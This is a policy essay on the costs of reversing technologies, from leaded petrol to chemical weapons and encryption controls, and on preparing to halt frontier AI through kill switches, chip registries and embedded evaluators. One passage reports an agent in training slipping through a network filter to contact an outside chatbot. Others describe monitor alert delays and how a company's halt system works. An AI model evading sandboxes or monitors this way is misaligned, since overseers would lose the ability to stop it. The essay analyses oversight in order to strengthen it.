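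Having few producers did not make a phase-out cheap. Germany had the fewest producers and probably the worst ratio of benefits to costs, while the United States removed lead from gasoline made by hundreds of refineries, with benefits to society that far exceeded the costs. When there are few producers, it is easier to know whom to regulate, but each has more to lose and more reason to go to court.

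Compensation had more effect on whether countries joined than on what the switch cost. Without the fund, China and India might have stayed outside the Montreal Protocol and supplied everyone else. The German payments came too late to have made the original decision easier.

Ease of detection explains how well a phase-out lasts, but not what it costs. Germany's nuclear phase-out was the least worthwhile of the three, even though nobody can secretly run a nuclear power station. Leaded petrol was in between on ease of detection. Refineries had to report their lead use every quarter, but in 1983 about 15.5% of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was cheaper at the pump. The EPA expected the 0.1-gram limit to stop most of this by making leaded petrol more expensive to produce, which was easier than checking drivers.

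Three cases are too few to separate five factors reliably. The finding about substitutes is the most secure because it follows directly from the estimates, which attribute most of the German cost to coal smoke. The other findings depend on comparing very different industries.

### The reversals that never happened

Forecasts of what a rule will cost are more often too high than too low. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with later results for 25 environmental and workplace rules. The forecast was too high for 12 of them and too low for 6. But costs were often lower than forecast when a rule had reduced emissions by less than planned, so the benefits may have been smaller too.

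*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) argues that such counts of overestimates don't prove that forecasters are biased. Suppose nine rules out of ten cost 80 units each and the tenth costs 280. The average is 100, so a forecaster who predicts 100 for every rule is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. A government that planned for every rule to cost 80 would be unprepared for the tenth.

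Completed phase-outs are also a biased sample, because governments are more likely to attempt those that cost less. EPA, for example, proposed its strictest lead limit only after large refiners had shown that they could meet it, so the low cost was part of the reason for the decision. Suppose ten technologies would cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units to abandon, and governments attempt only those costing 4 or less. Researchers would find an average cost of 2.5 units, while the average is 5.5 for all ten and 7.5 for those nobody attempted. Nobody has measured what it would cost a large country to give up cars or the internet, because no government has seriously tried.

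The German case shows that governments sometimes attempt an expensive reversal, usually after a shock. But the main harm from the phase-out was spread over thousands of people who would never know that coal smoke had shortened their lives. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Governments are less likely to attempt a reversal that visibly hurts voters, so researchers are less likely to have such a case to study.

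### What AI has in common with these cases

Frontier AI has few developers, as nuclear power had few owners, and these developers train their models in data centres that are hard to hide. If a government encouraged companies to build data centres and then ordered a halt, the owners might have a claim for compensation like E.ON's, though the law differs between countries. The sums would be much larger, since Germany's entire settlement was less than what Anthropic recently spent on research computing in two months.

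Illegal use of a model is much harder to detect once its weights are public. Illegal CFCs eventually showed up in the air, but someone who runs a copied model on private computers leaves no comparable trace. Advance notice could also backfire. A refinery that prepared early for the lead limits used less lead, whereas AI developers might rush to finish their largest training runs before the deadline.

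If only some developers restrict their models, users will probably switch to a competitor's, which may have weaker safeguards. A government that counted only the harm from the restricted models would repeat the mistake of counting the risk from nuclear reactors but not the pollution from the coal burned in their place.

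## What happened after moratoria and renunciations

Scientists and governments have also halted research and given up weapons. Some of these efforts proved difficult, although they should have been easier than closing a power station because few customers depended on the technologies. One halt ended within months at little cost. But the United States needed 38 years and about $40 billion to destroy its chemical weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly broke a ban on biological weapons for most of two decades.

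### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

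The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, and most agreed that the research should go ahead under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this work in the United States, issued the rules in July 1976. They required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

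The scientists therefore agreed to end the halt after seven months, and the full rules followed 17 months later. Researchers have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health, according to *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004). So the moratorium may not have prevented any accidents, but it helped scientists avoid restrictive laws. Legislators proposed several in the 1970s but passed none. The NIH could also amend its rules as evidence came in, and it did not propose replacing them until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on a broader biosafety policy.

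Complying with the moratorium was unusually easy. The people who asked for it would lose time themselves, and the NIH could later withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules. Everyone also knew which event was supposed to end the moratorium. Berg adds that scientists settled the matter before permanent opposition formed. He doubts that a similar conference could resolve later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells or genetically modified crops, because they involve economic interests and deep ethical disagreements.

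### The pause in virus research

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. The pause would end once officials adopted a policy for funding such work. The U.S. government (2014) expected this to take 12 months, but it took 38 months.

The pause affected 21 projects, and Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that ten of them eventually received exemptions. The government had reserved exemptions for research urgently necessary for public health or national security. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the ten exempted projects concerned influenza or MERS.

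The three-year pause on gain-of-function research delayed two influenza projects by more than four years. Both had passed scientific review in 2013, but their funds went to other research when the pause began. The NIH referred them for review under the new rules in 2018 and funded them in 2019, according to *Research Reviews*, a record kept by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Other researchers changed direction. One team told CIDRAP that it had studied related questions without using live viruses (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

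Under the rules that replaced the pause, the health department reviewed four projects up to 2024. It approved the two delayed projects with changes and rejected the riskiest parts of the other two. Four cases in seven years are too few to show whether the rules worked. The number may be low because researchers avoided dangerous experiments, or because agencies referred too few of them for review.

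A stricter US policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Any preparation the universities could not reuse was a transfer cost, much like the early spending by companies that prepared for Europe's AI Act.

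Trump's 2025 order suspending some life sciences research gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took 441. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous research that could produce any of seven listed outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily. An independent body will review borderline projects. The suspended research must wait until that body exists and agencies have issued detailed rules, which are due by mid-January 2027.

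The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the US ban on "dangerous" gain-of-function research affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The ban applies only to federally funded work, so laboratories with private or foreign money can continue, and nobody knows how much of the research has stopped.

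Both the 1974 moratorium and the 2014 pause were supposed to last until rules were agreed. The scientists at Asilomar probably finished sooner because they wanted to resume their own research, whereas officials lose little when a pause on other people's research runs late.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and limited the American programme to defensive research. His advisers saw little military use for them, since the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States destroyed its biological stocks by 1973. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, extended the ban to every country that joined, including the Soviet Union.

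The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time the treaty was adopted, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

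In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts disagreed about the cause for over a decade. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could then visit Sverdlovsk. The team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

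Biological weapons are especially hard to verify because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Destroying a stockpile proves little, since a laboratory can grow a new one from a small sample. The United States did end its weapons program, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Countries later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss violations and expose commercial secrets.

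As far as anyone has shown, the United States has kept to its renunciation of biological weapons for more than fifty years, even though the Soviet Union cheated. It lost little by doing so because it still had nuclear weapons. An AI developer that pauses alone has no comparable substitute for the model it gives up.

### Chemical weapons

In 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy its chemical weapons, which it kept at eight sites in the continental United States and on an island in the Pacific. The Army expected to finish in 1994 for $1.7 billion. By the time of GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997), the estimate had risen to $12.4 billion and the completion date had slipped to 2004. The Army destroyed the last weapon in July 2023.

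| Date of estimate | Total cost | Multiple of the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | 1 |
| 1996 | $12.4 billion | 7 |
| 1998 | $15 billion | 9 |
| 2001 | $24 billion | 14 |
| Outcome, 2023 | $40–42 billion | 24–25 |

The figures for 1998 and 2001 come from GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003). Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) puts the final cost at around $40 billion, and a New York Times report in The Salt Lake Tribune (2023) puts it at close to $42 billion. The estimates may not cover exactly the same work, and none allows for inflation. In 2023 prices, the first estimate would be about $4.8 billion, so the final cost was at least eight times as high.

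The Army had planned to burn the weapons where it stored them, but people living nearby feared pollution. States took longer than expected to issue permits, and Congress told the Army to study alternatives before building at the sites in Kentucky and Colorado. GAO reported that moving the weapons to fewer sites could have saved up to $2.6 billion in building and operating costs. But the Army and many members of Congress had rejected this in 1988 because transporting the weapons was too dangerous.

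The weapons were also hard to destroy because they packed explosives and poison together and weren't designed to be taken apart, as WHYY's *The world is officially ‘free’ of chemical weapons. Here’s what that means* explains. An arms-control expert quoted there also blames poor management and too little money. The last tenth of the stockpile was particularly expensive to destroy. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Chemical Demilitarization–Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Program* (2018) put the cost at $12.1 billion, about 30% of the final total.

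Nearly all of the $40 billion was a transfer cost, because a country that had never built the weapons would have had nothing to destroy. Officials who approved production decades earlier had little reason to count it. Even the officials responsible for the disposal missed most of it, because their estimate covered the engineering but not the time needed to get nearby residents' consent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, unlike the biological treaty, has inspectors. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) reports that every member country has eliminated its declared stocks. However, many countries accuse Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks, and investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons several times between 2013 and 2018. Inspectors can confirm the destruction of declared weapons much more easily than they can find undeclared ones. The treaty originally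 allowed ten years for disposal, but the United States took longer, and US officials worried that Iran, Syria and Russia would use the delays to accuse them of hypocrisy.

### Encryption software

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so American companies needed a licence to export it. In practice, they usually sold a weaker version abroad. Its keys, the secret numbers that unlock a message, were often only 40 bits long. The number of possible keys was therefore

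$$2^{40} \approx 1.1\ \text{trillion}$$

and a computer that tried a million keys a second would get through all of them in less than 13 days. In 1995 a French student needed eight days to break a message that the export version of the Netscape browser had encrypted. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys in the American version were far beyond anyone's reach.

But strong encryption was already available abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon left the country. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules exempted books, so anyone could take a copy abroad and scan it.

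The government loosened the controls in stages. From January 2000, companies could export most consumer products with keys of any length after a technical review. Foreign suppliers had made the controls less useful. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American software companies complained of lost sales, online shops needed secure payments, and critics had begun to win court cases on the ground that source code is a form of speech.

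The export controls on strong encryption had some effect while they lasted. Large companies obeyed them, so many people abroad used the weak encryption that came with their software. Individuals who wanted strong encryption could still get it, as they can now get a published AI model. Many websites and browsers continued to accept the weak export keys long after the keys stopped serving any purpose in 2000. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick these websites and browsers into using the weak keys, and programmers then had to remove support for them.

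### How typical these cases are

These cases are famous, so they may be unusual. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries have often delayed or abandoned strategically promising technologies that people then thought inevitable. He has collected about 160 possible examples, though he says many need much more analysis.

A list like this shows that restraint is possible, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the cases in which someone proposed restraint and failed. Restraint in 160 cases would be a rate of 50% if governments had seriously considered restraining 320 technologies, but 1% if they had considered 16,000. Maas points out that historians probably also miss many successful halts, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records. Those omissions would make restraint look rarer than it is.

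It can also be hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. Electric cars spread slowly in the twentieth century mainly because batteries were poor. A case counts as restraint only if somebody would otherwise have built the technology. The United States' renunciation of biological weapons is a doubtful example because its leaders considered them of little use, but the size of the Soviet programme shows that another government wanted them.

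Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists seemingly valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution or for ethical reasons, including medical research, nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. The list supports the claim that slowing a technology is ordinary. It is weaker evidence that complete halts are ordinary, because most of these fields continued under rules that made them slower or more expensive.

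### Profits and speed

The obvious objection to these comparisons is that none of the technologies was as profitable as AI or advanced as quickly. Grants funded the virus projects, and governments were the main customers for the weapons. Recombinant DNA attracted entrepreneurs early on, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), but they were still hoping for revenue, whereas Anthropic already takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. Of the five cases, encryption had the strongest commercial interests, and the government backed down in that case.

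Grace replies that people have slowed very profitable technologies too, and medicine is the best example. A new drug can earn billions of dollars a year, yet companies spend years on trials before selling it. They accept the delay because they can't legally sell the drug without approval, and neither can their competitors. Restraint is therefore possible despite large profits if a regulator controls access to the market, though such profits make a voluntary halt less likely to last. Such a rule would work less well for AI, because a developer can profit from a model without selling it, for example by using it to speed up its own research.

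The objection about speed is harder to answer. Officials needed 38 months to write the rules that ended the virus pause. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the cost of a frontier training run would rise about fifty-fold in that time. If developers carried on while officials worked, officials would end up with rules written for models long out of date. If developers stopped, the rules would stay relevant for longer, but a pause announced for one year would last more than three, and developers would still owe their lenders payments throughout.

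## Lowering the cost of a later change of plan

A government that may have to widen a river in forty years can ban building on the land beside it now. In the Waal case, much of the transfer cost came from houses built behind a new dike, and a ban would have kept houses off that land. A ban also costs the landowners money, because they have to keep farming land they could have sold for housing.

Preparation of this kind is like buying an option. It is worthwhile if

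$$K < p \times S$$

where $K$ is the cost of preparing, $p$ is the chance of a later switch, and $S$ is the amount by which preparation lowers the transfer cost, with both amounts in today's money. Suppose the ban costs landowners 1 unit a year for forty years, and moving the houses would otherwise cost 100 units. At a discount rate of 3%, $K$ is about 23 and $S$ about 31, so the ban pays only if the chance of widening the river is above 75%. The threshold is lower if the government can lift the ban once it learns that the river needs no more room.

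Early preparation is worth more when the transfer cost grows quickly. In the toy calculation for AI, the transfer cost grew by 60% a year and the chance of a switch was 50%. A measure that halved the transfer cost would be worth up to 1.9 units if the switch came after one year and 6.7 units if it came after four.

### A switch inside the developer

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the mechanism. Monitoring software sends the system the ID of a job that has to stop. When that job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software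 stores permissions briefly before checking them again. If the system fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the research jobs it covers.

An incident in September shows why OpenAI needed this. An agent in training found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and an employee confirmed seeing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped by itself, but it continued until staff shut it down about two and a half hours after the alert.

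The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the job. Staff have 30 minutes under the rules OpenAI published in August to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. If the alert took 12 minutes to arrive, as it did in September, an agent could be online for about 43 minutes. The new system can also pause a job without waiting for staff, which would cut this to less than 13 minutes.

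False alarms are fairly cheap. On the earlier assumptions, an idle one-gigawatt campus costs roughly $0.6 million an hour. Monitoring costs more, about a fifth as much as the computing it covers. A developer that already pays for monitoring should therefore let the monitoring system stop jobs on weak evidence, as long as the interruptions don't ruin long experiments.

A stated response time is limited evidence that the system would work in an emergency, and regular drills in front of outsiders would be better evidence. California's governor took a step towards this in September by signing an order that calls for a kill switch for frontier models and regular tests of it. But a switch inside one company's research clusters can't stop every copy of a model. Stan cites experts who point out that large models run in data centres around the world, which are built to keep working when one part fails,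 and that the developer may not control all of them.

### Registering chips before a halt

Governments would need more than a company's switch to stop AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of doing this. They favour an eventual halt, but argue that even people who don't should want governments to be able to order one. The plan has no detailed design yet. They suggest a minimal version might cover only the United States.

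Some of the technical measures needed to halt dangerous AI activities already exist. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the technological readiness of each measure in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness, July 2025 | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
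| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Knowledge of where to inspect |
| Inspecting data centres | High | A way to check declared sites |
| Moving chips into a few registered data centres | Medium | A halt that needs fewer inspectors |
| Chips that report their own location | Low | A way to find chips that someone has moved |
| Chips that enforce limits on their own use | Low | A halt on training that leaves other uses running |

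The grades suggest an order of work, though they don't cover cost or political support. Governments can start tracking shipments while engineers develop the chips in the last two rows.

Starting early also makes a registry more complete. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, a registry that recorded only new chips would cover at least nine-tenths of the total after two years. A government that waited two years to start would have to track down all the existing chips.

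*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would use such a registry. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitored those above $10^{22}$. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

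The draft would stop far more than frontier training. Its upper limit on training computation is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, which anyone can download, took about five times the limit to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They thought it would have been technically sufficient in late 2025 but could become weaker if algorithms improved or chips were more widely scattered.

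No government has yet verified another's halt in AI development. The nearest evidence comes from chemical weapons, where inspectors struggled to find undeclared stocks. A chip registry would probably have similar trouble finding undeclared chips, which is another reason to start one before many chips are unaccounted for.

### Contracts that survive a pause

A developer can also prepare by making sure its training chips can be put to other uses. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its August pause. For a longer pause, a developer would need data centres connected well enough to serve customers, and contracts that let it sublet or return capacity.

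The earlier figures give a rough limit on what this flexibility is worth. If a one-gigawatt campus does nothing but training, a pause costs $0.46 billion a month when the chips stand idle and about $0.11 billion when they recover three-quarters of their value in other work. With a 20% chance of a six-month pause, the developer should pay up to

$$0.2 \times 6 \times (0.46 - 0.11) \approx \$0.4\ \text{billion}$$

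for the right to reassign them, or about 1% of what the campus costs. Flexible contracts would help least in a pause by all developers, when everyone would have spare capacity to sublet. There is no good evidence yet of what cloud companies would charge for such a clause.

### Evaluators, safety cases and dormant laws

A regulator starting from nothing has to find experts, get them into the companies and teach them where the relevant records are. Embedded evaluators can do part of this work before a law exists. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. According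 to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

The direct cost of giving outside evaluators access is a few salaries, and the access creates some risk of leaks. Early evidence suggests that outsiders with access learn things the public can't. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It tentatively agreed, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but those examiners have legal authority, while METR is there by agreement. A law could give the same evaluators a right to stay.

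Safety cases could carry over too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as organised arguments, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for both self-regulation and government regulation, so a developer that writes them voluntarily would have less to change when a law took effect. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The evidence that they work for frontier training therefore comes mostly from industries with better-understood machines. A well-structured argument also doesn't help much if the developer both writes it and decides whether it is good enough.

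Legislators can prepare by passing a law early and having its duties start later. Suppose Congress needs a year to pass a law and the regulator needs another 18 months to hire staff and write standards. If this work begins only after a dangerous discovery, the duties start two and a half years later. If Congress has already passed the law and the regulator is ready, a trigger written into the law could bring the duties into force within weeks. However, the regulator's staff may have little to do for several years.

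A fixed start date alone is weaker, as Europe's postponement of its AI rules showed. Old statutes can still have large effects. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, whose small provisions on keeping species viable changed forest management in the Pacific Northwest, but only in the 1990s. This should encourage anyone who wants to write a lasting law, though they may not foresee where it will apply.

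### Testing a model before publishing it

The cheapest way to prepare for an open release is to give outside testers access while the weights are still private. In the earlier release example, a trial with a tenth of the users reduced early earnings by 3.6 units but was worth 0.45 units more than an immediate full release.

Barnett and colleagues judge that the technology for controlled access is ready, but that the technology for making models nobody can retrain for dangerous uses is far from ready. Testers should therefore try retraining the model themselves, as an attacker would, instead of only asking it questions. There is little evidence that trials change decisions. OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot all eventually published the models they tested (GPT-2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro), although Moonshot first reduced its model's ability to write attacks.

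Keeping the weights private for longer also protects the option of a pause. Barnett and colleagues consider limits on open release essential to most plans for a halt.

### When flexibility becomes an excuse

These measures don't make a model safer until somebody uses them. A government can register chips and fund evaluators for years while putting off the decision these measures were meant to make possible. A similar worry led the people involved in New Zealand's flood planning to prefer taking a larger measure immediately.

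Their preference can be sound economics. Suppose a large measure costs 10 units now, while a small one costs 4 and there is a 50% chance that it will need a 5-unit extension. If the extension is necessary but nobody builds it, the damage is 20 units. When $q$ is the chance that a later government fails to act, the small measure has an expected cost of

$$4 + 0.5\,[5(1-q) + 20q] = 6.5 + 7.5q$$

This is less than 10 only if $q$ is below about 47%. Planners should start small if they trust their successors, and otherwise build the large measure now.

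Levin and colleagues also distrust later governments but recommend a different remedy. They study climate policy, where politicians keep promising future cuts and abandon them when the costs come due. They compare this to a smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, because she knows she will want them by then. They say policymakers should likewise ask what would make a policy hard to reverse from the start, what would strengthen its support over time, and what would extend that support to more people. They consider the first useful but only the last two essential.

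They also oppose large measures that demand immediate change from everyone, because these either fail to win support or provoke a backlash. They prefer small steps that give people a reason to defend them. For example, the US health reform under President Obama let children stay on their parents' insurance until age 26, which immediately gave many families a reason to protect the reform. American refiners similarly defended the lead limits once they had bought the equipment to comply.

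A policy that is hard to reverse has a high transfer cost by design, which seems to contradict the case for flexibility. A law can reduce this conflict by fixing some things and leaving others open. Levin and colleagues note that officials can change technical settings, such as a speed limit, much more easily than a policy's goals. A legislature could make the duty to register chips and admit evaluators hard to repeal, while letting a regulator adjust the computing threshold every year. This would commit it to keeping the ability to stop, without deciding in advance when to use it. If the legislature doubts that anyone would use that ability, it should also write into the law what would trigger a stop.

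### Rivals and the person at the switch

Preparing for a possible halt can alarm the people it is meant to reassure. A registry of every large data centre would help inspectors, but also help a rival choose targets for sabotage. Barnett and Scher describe a possible future in which states hold back one another's AI projects by threatening such sabotage. A developer that sees the registry being built might expect limits and rush its largest training run. Nobody has measured how likely these reactions are. Governments could reduce the danger by accepting the same inspections they ask of others and by announcing what would lead them to order a halt.

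A halt system also gives power to whoever controls it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or stopped. A rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave that decision to the companies. A minister could use the power against a company that had offended the government, while a company might hesitate to stop its most profitable model. Stan reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the rival bill in September.

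Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more. Barnett and Scher also ask how to keep hackers or a misaligned AI from seizing the controls. A system that blocks all requests when it fails is safer against a runaway model, but anyone who can break it can halt a company's frontier research.

Requiring several people to approve a stop makes abuse harder, but it also lets any one of them block a necessary stop. A better rule would let one official order a stop of a few days and require a court to approve anything longer. This would allow a justified stop to take effect immediately while limiting the harm from a wrongful one.

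The table compares first moves by the choices they leave for later.

| First move | Later moves that stay open | Later moves that become harder or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Continue development without preparing to stop | Any law, and open or restricted release of new models | A quick halt, and a verified one once many chips are unregistered |
| Continue development with halt systems and registered chips | A pause at short notice, inspections, and a return to training | Keeping the location of data centres secret from the government |
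| Pause alone | Resuming, or joining a wider pause | Recovering the lost lead |
| Pause together, with inspectors | Extending the pause, or resuming in steps | Resuming secretly |
| Rely on voluntary commitments | A law that adopts the same tests and auditors | A law that sets a different standard, once companies have built around their own |
| Pass a law with a trigger for later duties | Quick enforcement, and changes to its thresholds | Repeal, once companies and auditors depend on it |
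| Give testers access and keep the weights private | Publication, wider access, or withdrawal | None permanently, though most researchers can't examine the weights in the meantime |
| Publish the weights | Restricting later models, and strengthening defences | Withdrawing the model, or halting its use |
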